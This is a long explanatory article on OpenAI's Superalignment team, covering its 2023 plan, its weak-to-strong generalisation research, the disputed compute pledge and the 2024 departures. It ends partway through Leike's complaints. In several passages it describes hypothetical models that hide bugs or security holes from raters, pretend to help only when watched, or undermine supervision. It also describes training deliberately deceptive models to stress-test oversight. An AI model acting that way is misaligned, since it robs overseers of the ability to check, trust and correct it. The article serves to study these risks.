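# The Dissolution of OpenAI's Superalignment Team and What Departing Researchers Concluded About Alignment Work

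## The 2023 plan and how its success was to be judged

The Superalignment team was a research group inside OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. From July 2023 to May 2024 it studied how people could keep control of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people across nearly all tasks. Nobody yet faced this problem in practice. OpenAI gave the team four years but dissolved it after ten months, when both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. Over the next two and a half years other researchers left OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, some with warnings of their own.

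The team worked on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Leike, who had been the company's head of alignment since 2021 and had previously worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They published their plan on 5 July 2023 in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a short announcement that also advertised jobs. Leike then explained the plan at length in two podcast interviews that summer. One was with Daniel Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP), and the other was with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Sutskever added little to the announcement publicly, so nearly everything outsiders knew about the team's standards came from Leike.

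### Why human feedback would stop working

In 2023 the usual way to align a language model was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Leike had helped develop with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. In RLHF, people compare several of the model's answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model.

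RLHF worked better than Leike had expected. He told Filan that InstructGPT was OpenAI's first real attempt to align a real-world system with RLHF. People preferred a small version of InstructGPT to the raw GPT-3, which was about a hundred times larger. The tuning took less than 2% of the compute (the computing capacity used to train and run AI models) that went into GPT-3's original training.

But RLHF depends on raters being able to tell better answers from worse ones. Leike told Wiblin that they mostly could with ChatGPT in 2023, because its tasks were not very complex, but that this would change as models took on work that people could not check. If a model writes a long program, for example, a reviewer will catch some bugs and miss others, and will lower the rating only for the bugs they catch. The model could learn to avoid all bugs or only those a reviewer would notice, because the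 ratings are equally consistent with both. The ratings also contain information about what reviewers overlook, which a model would need to put a security hole where nobody will find it.

Raters also train the model to make things up when they reward a false statement because they believe it, and to withhold information it has when they mark down a true statement because they do not recognise it. Leike found it slightly crazy that RLHF worked as well as it did.

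OpenAI said that people could not reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, so its existing techniques "will not scale to superintelligence", and that it had no replacement. In a footnote, it listed other assumptions that might fail: that models would keep behaving well in conditions unlike their training, and that they could not detect and undermine supervision. If models can undermine supervision, the problem is more than a shortage of expert raters. Leike asked Wiblin to picture two systems, one that really tries to help and one that only pretends to when people are watching. Both would get the same ratings, so collecting more ratings would not help people tell them apart.

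### The plan of July 2023

The team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI able to do alignment research about as well as a person, rather than have OpenAI's staff align superintelligence directly. Leike said he had no idea how to align a system vastly smarter than people, and that perhaps nobody alive could work it out. Once OpenAI had an automated researcher it could trust, it would run that system at enormous scale to align the next, somewhat stronger model. *AISN 14*, a newsletter from July 2023, describes a chain in which each aligned system aligns a more capable successor.

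Leike had proposed the idea on his blog in March 2022, calling it an "alignment MVP" after the start-up term "minimum viable product". A later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, uses his term and requires performance at or above the level of top human experts. It argues that machines at that level could do whatever human researchers would have done, only much faster.

He expected machines to take over the work task by task. Some tasks, such as coding and running experiments, look like ordinary machine-learning engineering, and he assumed the rest of the industry would automate those regardless. The team could make a difference on tasks specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiment would most improve oversight. He told Filan that he wanted machines to do 99% or 99.9% of the work. If human time is the bottleneck, total output can grow a hundredfold when people do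 only 1% of the tasks, and a thousandfold when they do 0.1%. This holds only if checking the machines' work takes almost no human time, and most of the plan was about how to achieve that.

Leike said the team's job was to make sure that a model able to do research could be trusted to work on alignment. Many readers thought the announcement meant the team would build a brilliant machine-learning researcher, but he denied this and said that models able to do research were coming anyway. An untrustworthy model could recommend techniques that look sound but give it, or its successors, more power.

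OpenAI divided the job into three parts: a training method that scales, validation of the result, and a stress test of the whole process.

For training, the team needed something better than an unaided human rater. Its main candidate was scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge AI work that they could not judge alone. In the simplest version, one model writes a program and another critiques it. A person who would have missed a bug can often confirm it once the critique points it out. Leike's case relied heavily on this asymmetry, which he summed up as evaluation being easier than generation. He had some supporting data from a randomised experiment with a model of the GPT-3.5 generation, in which people who saw machine-written critiques found 50% more flaws in summaries.

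Leike also had a way to measure oversight on tasks where nobody knows the right answer. Researchers take a piece of work, make a second version with a subtle flaw, and show people one of the two at random to see whether they catch the flaw. They can then compare how often a model trained to tell the flawed version from the original (the discriminator) succeeds with how often the same underlying model mentions the flaw when asked for a critique. Leike called the difference the discriminator-critique gap. In a hypothetical case where a model picked out the flawed version 90% of the time and mentioned the flaw 60% of the time, the gap would be 30 points, and the model would often have failed to mention flaws it could detect. Leike said a large gap would be very worrying and a small one "somewhat reassuring".

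Filan pointed out that the measure could be misleading. If people are easily fooled, they may end up training a critic whose complaints only sound good and a discriminator with the same blind spots, so the gap would be small while real flaws stayed hidden. Leike agreed that this was one of the key things the team had to figure out. He proposed testing for it by deliberately training a deceptive model and checking whether the oversight flagged it.

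Even good oversight leaves some answers unchecked, so the team wanted to understand generalisation, or how a model trained on cases people can judge behaves on cases they cannot. Its experiments used a small model as a stand-in for the human judge. Researchers would train a much larger model only on the questions the small model got right, then measure how well it did on the remaining, harder questions.

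Validation called for tools that were kept separate from training. OpenAI planned automated searches for bad behaviour and for problems inside the network. Earlier in 2023 it had made a first attempt at searching inside a network, using GPT-4 to write a short explanation of what each of roughly 300,000 neurons in the older GPT-2 responded to. GPT-4 then scored the explanations by how well they predicted each neuron's activity. Leike acknowledged that most of the explanations were not very good, but he liked that the method covered every part of the network and could be improved with more compute. He also warned against training a model until such tools stopped finding anything, because that would probably make the tools useless.

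In the stress test, researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their methods detected them. The models' hidden goal would be trivial, such as running a command that does nothing. Leike compared it to hiring someone to break into your building and shake your hand. The team could trust its defences more if it had to work harder to produce a model that evaded them.

### Early doubts about the method

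Zvi Mowshowitz wrote the most thorough early critique, *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), in his newsletter. He admired the announcement, praised its statement of the problem highly and called the commitment real, but he was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan. Leike answered him point by point in the comments.

Mowshowitz compared a chain of models aligning one another to a game of telephone, in which each link inherits the errors of the last. Leike replied that this misdescribed the chain, because people would still do the aligning and the models would only supply ideas. If people align model B and it suggests a better training technique, people then use that technique to train model C or to retrain B from the start. He likened this to the development of compilers, the programs that turn a programming language into machine code. Engineers wrote a crude first compiler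 by hand and used it to build better ones, which was not circular. This is a good answer as long as people can judge B's idea on its merits. If they can't, they are trusting B, and its errors could still pass to the next model.

Critics also questioned the plan's target, a roughly human-level AI that could do alignment research. Mowshowitz argued that such an AI could do most other research too, including research that makes AI more powerful. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, told Reuters that developers had to solve alignment before they built human-level intelligence, since otherwise they would not control it. Leike responded that alignment comes in degrees, and that making a roughly human-level system aligned enough to help is much easier than solving the problem for good. Leahy called this sensible but asked how OpenAI would keep the system from exceeding human level. Mowshowitz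 had raised a similar point, and Leike told him that models were passing through the human range fairly slowly. GPT-4 was better than some people and worse than others at many tasks, so Leike expected a period in which models would be useful for alignment research and still manageable.

Leike had raised the most awkward part of this objection himself. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes his March 2022 essay, where he wrote that a system close in design to an alignment MVP might speed up AI progress more than alignment progress, because the two kinds of work are so similar in practice. He gave Filan two responses. First, people would automate AI research whatever alignment researchers did. Second, the alignment community was far smaller than the one racing to make AI more capable, so equal help to both would benefit alignment more. Mowshowitz thought the first response was an argument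 for pessimism. The second depends on the help being equal, and nobody had any evidence on that in 2023.

Leike and Mowshowitz also disagreed about whether evaluation is easier than generation. Mowshowitz granted that it often is, but argued that if evaluation is easy in 99% of cases and hard in 1%, deception will turn up in the 1%, so being easy on average proves little. Leike conceded that it can be very hard to tell who is ahead in a game of chess, but pointed out that it is easy to tell who has won. This supports his view only if someone can see the final result of an alignment effort before it does harm, which was itself in dispute.

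### The tests of the plan

Some of the checks described so far are tests of a model, which it must pass before its developer trains it further, uses it or releases it. Leike said, for example, that a model would fail if researchers looked inside it and found evidence of secret plotting. A test of the plan instead sets, in advance, a condition under which a developer would conclude that its alignment approach has succeeded or failed. A company can run many tests of models without ever having to decide whether its approach is working.

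The plan's best-known test was its deadline. OpenAI aimed to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years, by July 2027, which is still seven months away. Leike confirmed to Filan that this meant both building the automated researcher and using it to find out how to align something vastly smarter than people. He called the goal ambitious and said he had picked four years because he could realistically plan for that period and it would still be useful if AI moved fast.

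OpenAI said in a footnote that solving the problem would include "providing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community". If the company could not reach a very high level of confidence, it hoped that its findings would let others "plan appropriately". Leike wanted outside auditors. He told Filan that it is easy to convince yourself of things you have an incentive to believe, and that his own team was badly placed to audit OpenAI's models because it was part of OpenAI. He told Wiblin that experts should be able to go through the data and the code.

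This was a stricter standard than most companies set themselves, but it left the judgment to a large group of people with no way to reach a decision. The reactions that Mowshowitz collected show that the group was also badly divided. Leahy thought it obvious that the plan would fail. Richard Ngo replied that most machine-learning researchers did not expect misalignment to be a problem. Mowshowitz disputed this, citing a survey in which 58% of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, said that alignment could not be "solved" at all, just as engineers never solved jet engine safety but kept refining the engines. Ajeya Cotra agreed with him on that point, though she takes the dangers far more seriously. When people disagree about what the problem is, some will accept a solution much too easily and others will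 never accept one.

Leike gave Filan two interim milestones by working back from the deadline. By mid-2025, the team would want a good sense of which techniques could align the automated researcher, and enough confidence in them that most of the remaining work was engineering. By mid-2026, three years in, it would want to be mostly done with the automated researcher. If models were still too weak to do useful research by then, he said, the project would take longer, "but for the best reasons", because the danger would also be further off. The team had already tried to get help from GPT-4 and found it was not smart enough.

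The condition is reasonable, but it leaves out the case in which capable models arrive on schedule and the alignment methods do not. Filan asked Leike about that case. "We have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal," Leike said, adding that the team was accountable to that goal. He said the next step would depend on the state of the world. There might be a way to get more time, or the approach might have been misguided, in which case the team should change it. He conceded that this was a high-level answer.

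Wiblin pressed Leike on the same case, in which a dangerous model was close to release. Leike said the team would have to be honest about where it stood and publish the evidence so that others could reach the same conclusion. He said that would be the time to argue that every leading laboratory should slow down and put more resources into alignment. A listener asked whether OpenAI would commit to not deploying systems above some level of capability without a broad scientific consensus that they were aligned. Leike did not offer such a commitment. He answered that he did not think the world would let the company build something catastrophically dangerous.

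Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, asked on Twitter how the team would tell if it was failing or moving too slowly. Leike replied, in an exchange Mowshowitz reproduces, that the team would watch the data as they came in: local progress on each part of the research, how well the alignment of GPT-5 (then the next planned model) went, and how fast the technology developed. Mowshowitz said that using GPT-5's alignment to measure superalignment would be fatal, since a method can work on a model precisely because the model is too weak to get around it. Leike agreed that a better-behaved GPT-5 would not show that anyone had solved alignment for superintelligence, but methods meant for an automated researcher had to start working on some weaker model first, and GPT-5 was a good candidate. GPT-5 was therefore a much better test of failure than of success.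 Leike seems to have kept to this view. In 2026 he told Transformer, for its article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that the field was still doing alignment "on easy mode" because its models were not really superhuman yet.

Leike told Filan that he put the chance of some version of the plan eventually aligning superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. (A play-money prediction market gave the team a 15% chance, but on the harder question of whether it would succeed within four years.) One reason for his optimism was how well RLHF had worked on language models, and he acknowledged that if it had failed, he would have had to conclude that alignment was harder than he thought. He did not name a future result that would lower his estimate. The closest he came to a standing rule was in his December 2022 essay, where he wrote that the burden of proof always lies on showing that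 a new system is sufficiently aligned. (The essay's opening appears in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*.) This rule sets a demanding test for a model but doesn't cover when to give up on an approach.

When Wiblin asked what kept him awake, he said that scalable oversight might not work, that the team might be measuring the wrong thing, and that it might have made the wrong research bets. Each of these worries could have become a test if he had attached a number and a date to it.

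The table lists the tests of the plan as of summer 2023. A dash means that neither OpenAI nor Leike had given that information by then.

| Test | What is observed | Who judges | By when | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year goal | A solution to the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence | — | July 2027 | After a miss, tell the public; perhaps seek more time or change approach |
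| Footnote on success | Evidence and arguments that convince | The machine learning and safety community | — | If confidence falls short, the findings help others to plan |
| Two-year milestone | A set of techniques good enough to align the automated researcher | The team | Mid-2025 | — |
| Three-year milestone | An automated researcher that is mostly done | — | Mid-2026 | If models are too weak, more time; if alignment lags, — |
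| GPT-5 as a testing ground | Whether the team's methods make GPT-5 more aligned | — | When GPT-5 is ready | — |
| Capability ahead of alignment | Very powerful models without adequate alignment methods | For deployment, OpenAI's board | — | Publish the evidence and argue for slowing down |

Together, the goal and its footnote identify who would judge success and set a date. The interim tests are much weaker. If the team had reached mid-2025 without its set of techniques, it would have been behind schedule, with no further consequence. The consequences Leike did describe were limited to informing people, and he did not say that a failed test would oblige OpenAI to stop anything.

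At the time, Geoffrey Miller, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, demanded a binding commitment that OpenAI would abandon work on more capable AI if it had not solved alignment within four years. Without one, he said, the safety talk was "vacuous PR". Jeffrey Ladish observed that OpenAI had not explained how the team would tell when its plans had failed. Mowshowitz also wanted more thought about failure, but was less sure than Miller that a binding promise would help. Such a promise would give the company another reason to persuade itself that it had succeeded. He bet against the team in the prediction market, where the team's own verdict decided the outcome, and described the bet as partly a vote of confidence that its members would not fool themselves.

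Someone else in the same discussion hoped that Sutskever would write down his core assumptions in a form that evidence could refute. Sherjil Ozair replied that Sutskever did not work that way. According to Ozair, he believed that every problem had a solution, tried everything, and was slow to declare any approach a failure. That temperament may be good for research, but it was not going to produce a written set of refutable assumptions.

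All the tests in the table concerned the research or the technology. None covered the possibility that the team would lose its resources or leaders before anyone had results to judge, and this gap mattered most in the end. The earliest date in the table is mid-2025, but OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, so none of the dated tests came due while the team existed.

Leike discussed commercial pressure with both interviewers. He told Filan that he badly wanted to avoid a situation in which experts are still uneasy about a model while each week of delay costs the company a lot of money and the pressure to release grows. He proposed better measurement so that there would be less to argue about. Wiblin asked what would happen if the team told colleagues it was frightened and they ignored it for commercial reasons or because of internal politics. Leike said the decision would not be up to him.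 OpenAI ran safety reviews before each release, and the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company stood above those reviews and could refuse to deploy a model regardless of the commercial case for it. Later in the same interview, Leike raised an objection that others might make, that doing alignment research inside an AI company creates competing incentives. He replied that such companies had the money and the newest models.

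OpenAI had pledged the effort a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023. Leike told Wiblin he was fairly confident that the team could make the case for more if it needed it and had a good plan for using it. Neither Leike nor OpenAI said what anyone should conclude if the promised compute did not arrive.

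## The team's research and its share of computing power, July 2023 to April 2024

There was no dated test of the research, so we can only judge whether it was already failing by what it produced. The main result appeared in December 2023, five months into the planned four years. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a weak supervisor can get a much stronger model to use its full abilities. Leike and Sutskever were among the twelve authors. The work came from the team's generalisation group, which Collin Burns led.

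### Weak models as teachers

As in the setup Leike had described to Filan, a small model stood in for the supervisor and a large one for the superintelligence. The researchers made the test harder by having the small model label everything, so its mistakes went into the training data, as a human rater's would.

A large model trained on a small model's answers could learn to reproduce them, errors included. Burns and colleagues argued that it could avoid this because a large pretrained model already has most of the relevant knowledge. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The small model's answers then only have to indicate which part of that knowledge the large model should use.

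Each experiment needed three models. The researchers fine-tuned the small model on correct answers and had it label a fresh set of examples. They fine-tuned the large model, or student, on those labels. Finally they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to estimate the best it could do, which they called the strong ceiling. They scored the student by the share of the gap that it closed:

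performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of test questions right and the large model gets 90% when trained on correct answers. If the large model gets 75% when trained on the small model's labels, it has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or half, of the gap. A score of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and a score of 1 means it did as well as it does when trained on correct answers.

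The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pretraining the smallest. In the most extreme pairings, a model at roughly the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4.

### Good results on language, poor ones on reward models

The students did best on 22 standard language datasets that the researchers turned into choices between two answers. The datasets covered subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. Students beat their teachers in nearly every pairing. They recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Larger students recovered more of the gap than smaller ones, which is encouraging if the eventual student is a superintelligence.

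The trend was the opposite in chess, where the models had to find the best first move in puzzles from the website Lichess. For any given teacher, a larger student recovered less of the gap. Students recovered over 40% of it when teacher and student were close in size, but almost nothing when the teacher was one of the smallest models.

The worst results came from reward modelling, the task closest to real alignment work, for which the researchers used the data behind ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the teacher was not much smaller. In the example above, a recovery of 10% would take the student from 60% to only 63%. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. OpenAI had started the team because it expected this problem, so the finding supported its diagnosis,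 but the team still had no remedy.

The researchers tried several simple remedies, of which an added confidence loss was the most successful. Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it departs from the teacher's label. The extra term rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even if the label contradicts it. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In the example, that would raise the student's accuracy from 67.5% to 84%. The students also copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, as intended. The method did slightly worse than plain training with small students, and on some datasets it did not help.

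The confidence loss relies on the assumption that the student's confident answer is the one the supervisor would want, which matters more for alignment than for sentiment analysis. A model that only pretends to help could be very confident in answers that nobody wanted, and training it to trust itself over its supervisor would not improve them. Even with a recovery of 80%, the student in the example still gets six questions in every hundred wrong that it could have got right. Mowshowitz had argued that deception would turn up among remaining errors like these.

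The researchers also tested what they call bootstrapping, a chain in which each model labels data for a slightly larger one. This is the closest the paper comes to testing Mowshowitz's game of telephone. Going from the smallest model to the largest through two intermediate sizes clearly helped in chess, where small steps had worked and big ones had not. It helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. No person checked the labels in these chains, so the experiment tested a cruder arrangement than the one Leike had defended, in which people do the alignment at every step.

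For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student on the ChatGPT conversations without the human ratings, to make it more familiar with the material. This raised the recovery by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping the training at the best moment raised it to 30–40%, but finding that moment required the correct answers, which nobody would have for a superhuman model. The researchers called this cheating and reported it only to show what might be possible.

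When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had gone through the data once, because it had begun to learn the teacher's errors. Stopping early therefore helped. On language tasks, stopping at the ideal moment improved the recovery by about 15 points over training to the end.

Later theoretical work supports this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower limits on the student's error and on how well its confidence matches its accuracy. The main constraints are the weak model's quality and the training objective, and too much training on weak labels does harm. For tasks where the model predicts a quantity or a probability distribution, the paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the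 amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. If the student copies its teacher perfectly, the disagreement is zero and no gain is guaranteed. The result helps explain the original finding where the assumptions hold, but the student's performance still depends heavily on a good supervisor.

### How far the analogy goes

Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments might be easier than the real problem in some ways. Large models had some trouble imitating small ones, and larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, since they learn from human writing. A superhuman model might therefore easily learn to give the answer a human rater would give instead of a better one, in which case the 2023 scores are too optimistic.

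The large models' pretraining data also contained examples of people doing similar tasks. For example, it very likely included, in some form, simple science questions like those in one of the test sets. A superhuman model's most important knowledge may not appear in any human text, and it may be harder to draw out. The researchers made a first attempt at this problem with images. They used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to teach models that had learned from pictures without labels, and these models still did much better than AlexNet.

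"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" measured how accurately reward models judged pairs of answers, but left out the last step of RLHF, which is training another model to score well with those reward models. A reward model can look accurate on a fixed set of answers and still have faults that another model learns to exploit when trained against it. The paper listed as an open question whether its methods would hold up under such training.

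The paper also discusses what would convince its authors that they had a "solution" to superalignment. They said they had no complete answer, but they expected to need experiments that resemble the real problem more closely, methods that keep working at larger scales, and an understanding of when and why those methods work. Good benchmark scores alone would not justify enough trust. This is sensible, but the plan still lacked a test. The team now had a number it could track, and nobody said how high it had to go, on which tasks, or by when.

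Leike had told Yudkowsky that the standard was local progress on each part of the research, and by that standard the team was not failing in December 2023. It had found an inexpensive way to study one part of the problem and had improved on its starting point within months. But it was still far from the mid-2025 milestone, a set of techniques good enough to align an automated researcher. None of its methods worked in every setting, and they worked least well on reward models.

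The rest of the team's output was smaller or came later. In December 2023, OpenAI released code for the experiments and offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers. In June 2024, after the team's break-up, OpenAI published two papers that Leike co-wrote, one on models that critique code and one on finding interpretable features in GPT-4. The team's publication list in May 2024 therefore understated its work on oversight and interpretability.

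### What a fifth of the compute meant

Compute mattered more to this team than to most research groups because, as Leike told Filan, one of its main bets was that it could use compute to make progress on alignment. It could generate many critiques of an answer and keep the best, run automated searches through every part of a network, and eventually run large numbers of automated researchers. The team had about 20 people in the summer of 2023. Leike did not expect it to pass a hundred within the four years, and most of the growth was supposed to come from automated researchers.

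OpenAI had promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike told Filan that "secured to date" covered the compute OpenAI could already use and the compute it had ordered. He thought the commitment was the largest single investment in alignment so far, and plausibly larger than all the others combined. A much bigger share would have raised doubts about whether OpenAI could provide it and still train leading models.

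OpenAI had promised a fixed amount of computing power, which would become a smaller share of its total as that total grew. If the total rose tenfold, a fifth of the July 2023 amount would be 2% of the new total. Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep the share at 20% as it acquired more computing power. Leike said that this depended on how things went, and that the team might need much less than the promised amount or much more.

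*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, quotes a source who said that nobody had given the team clear rules for calculating even the fixed amount. The source listed three possibilities: 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1–2% in each of the first three years with most of the commitment left for the fourth. The table shows the compute each would provide at a company that had secured 100 units by July 2023, where one unit is 1% of that capacity for a year. The last row shows what the team would have received if it had been given a fifth of the company's total compute each year and that total had doubled annually, although OpenAI never promised a constant share.

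| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 amount every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of it every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% a year at first, the rest in year four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| A fifth of a company that doubles yearly | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, so only the first column applied. In that column, the three readings of the actual promise differ by a factor of twenty. Some delay was also to be expected, because the promise included chips still on order. A company that wanted to spend almost nothing in the first year could have done so and still claimed to be keeping its promise.

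### What the team asked for and what it got

Kahn published his findings on 21 May 2024, days after the break-up. About six people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI had never given it anything close to 20% of the compute secured as of July 2023. The team received a far smaller allocation from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also request extra "flex" compute for projects that came up between budget meetings. The sources said the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. One source said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

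OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. His sources were all anonymous and said they feared for their jobs, their shares in the company or both. Their accounts agree on the main point and are consistent with Leike's public complaint, after he resigned, that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. But none gave Kahn a figure for how much compute the team received, and OpenAI could have replied that most of the compute was due later.

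The refused requests suggest that the low figure had other causes besides the team's unreadiness to use more compute. In 2023 Leike had said that the team still had a lot of work to do before it could spend so much compute wisely, and 25 people might well have been unable to use a fifth of it in their first year. But if that had been the only reason, OpenAI would have had little need to refuse requests for more while the team's total was still far below the pledge.

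The shortage also made it harder to test the plan. If the team had reached mid-2025 without good techniques, its leaders could have blamed the lack of compute, and OpenAI's management could have blamed the research. Nobody could have told which was right without knowing what the team would have done with the resources it had expected.

### The November 2023 board crisis

In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever, a board member, voted for the removal and told Altman the news. The staff rebelled, Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever and several others then left the board.

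Sutskever, one of the Superalignment team's two leaders, stopped leading it in practice six months before he formally resigned. Some reports said he still led it remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this. They said he never came back to work, had no access to the team's research and played no part in directing it. They also considered him the only person on the team with enough influence inside OpenAI to argue successfully for its compute. Five of them said the team's compute problems got worse after the crisis. Another source disputed this timing, saying the team had been short of compute from the start.

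Sutskever's later testimony makes the earlier date somewhat more plausible. He testified in Oakland in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI, which Musk cofounded, of abandoning its charitable mission. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever told the court that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. So when OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, the more powerful of its two leaders was already considering removing the chief executive whose company had promised the team its compute. The team depended on a relationship that was in trouble before the work began, though the testimony does not show that the conflict affected the team's budget.

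The crisis also showed that the board's power to refuse a release, the safeguard Leike had described to Wiblin, was a much weaker check than he had suggested. The board had used its greatest power when it dismissed Altman, over his candour rather than any model, but within days he was back and several of the people who had voted against him were gone. Fortune (2026) reported Sutskever's explanation that he changed sides and signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed. The board had been forced to choose between its decision and the company's survival.

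### Evidence from 2026

The first reported figure for the team's compute appeared in April 2026, almost two years after the break-up. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported that the team had received only about 1–2%, and on the oldest hardware. If this is a share of all the compute OpenAI had at the time, whether it met the pledge depends on how fast that total was growing. For 2% of the total to equal a fifth of the July 2023 amount, OpenAI's compute would have had to grow tenfold within the team's ten months, and for 1%, twentyfold. If the pledge meant 5% a year, growth of two and a half to five times would have been enough. If it allowed OpenAI to leave most of the compute until the fourth year, the total would not have needed to grow at all.

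Only that last reading comfortably clears OpenAI, and it is hard to reconcile with what Leike told Filan in 2023. He said that the size of the pledge was meant to show that the company was serious, and that it meant "there will be compute" for the team's strategy. The team aimed to have its automated researcher mostly built by the end of the third year, so a promise to deliver nearly all the computing power in the final year would have suited that plan poorly. The sources' claim that OpenAI broke the spirit of its pledge is therefore well supported, but whether it broke the exact terms depends on a schedule that it never published.

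Sutskever testified at the trial that the team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", AI News (2026) reported. His testimony shows how one of the team's leaders valued its work, but it is little evidence of how the company divided its chips. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, was among three witnesses that day who suggested that the company was not properly fulfilling its mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). That is a much broader charge than the one about compute.

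Harrison Dupré reports that Murati, in a video deposition, said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's safety board. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. Her testimony is a reason to doubt that the pre-release safety reviews Leike had cited to Wiblin worked reliably, though it concerned only one model.

The jury found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for his claims, and the case ended without a decision on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, AM 870 The Answer reported.

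## The departures of May 2024 and what Leike said

Sutskever's departure became public on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a flagship model that handled text, audio and video. In a message to staff that OpenAI (2024) published, Altman praised Sutskever and named Jakub Pachocki as chief scientist. Pachocki had been director of research and had led the development of GPT-4.

Within hours Leike posted only "I resigned" on X (formerly Twitter). Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*, dates the post to Tuesday, while Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* dates it to Wednesday, probably because of time zones. People who leave a company usually thank it, and many who left OpenAI had signed agreements not to criticise it, so some readers took the two words as criticism.

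Leike's last day was Thursday 16 May. On Friday he posted a long thread explaining why he left. The same day, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever's Exit* (2024) reported that the Superalignment team effectively no longer existed. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. John Schulman, a cofounder who worked on language models, became scientific lead for alignment. Altman replied briefly to Leike on Friday, and he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a longer answer on Saturday 18 May.

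The break-up may have begun before the resignations. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that OpenAI said it had begun integrating the team into others "weeks ago". If so, OpenAI started taking the team apart while Leike still formally led it, and the break-up may have been both a cause and a result of his resignation. Leike did not mention the break-up in his thread. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was on the team during a two-year leave from academia, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that Leike's resignation shocked him and that OpenAI was splitting up the team and merging it into others.

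OpenAI had already dismissed two other team members, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April. With the May departures, four of the twelve people who wrote the weak-to-strong paper had left within five months of its publication. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that OpenAI would announce by the end of June 2027 that it had met its four-year goal fell to 3%.

### Leike's four complaints

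Leike began his statement, which is reproduced in full in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus*, by praising his team and its results and saying that more exciting work would come out soon. He called leaving one of the hardest things he had ever done, because people urgently needed to work out how to control AI much smarter than themselves. He said he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for that research.

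Leike then said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He was in the best position to know this, and neither Altman nor Brockman denied it. A person familiar with the situation told Bloomberg that Sutskever's exit was the last straw. Losing his most powerful ally would explain why Leike left when he did, even if the research had suffered no setback.

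His second complaint was about compute. He said that over the previous few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough compute. Company records could settle this, and the reporting from 2024 and 2026 broadly supports him. His wording was milder than the anonymous sources', and he did not mention the 20% pledge.

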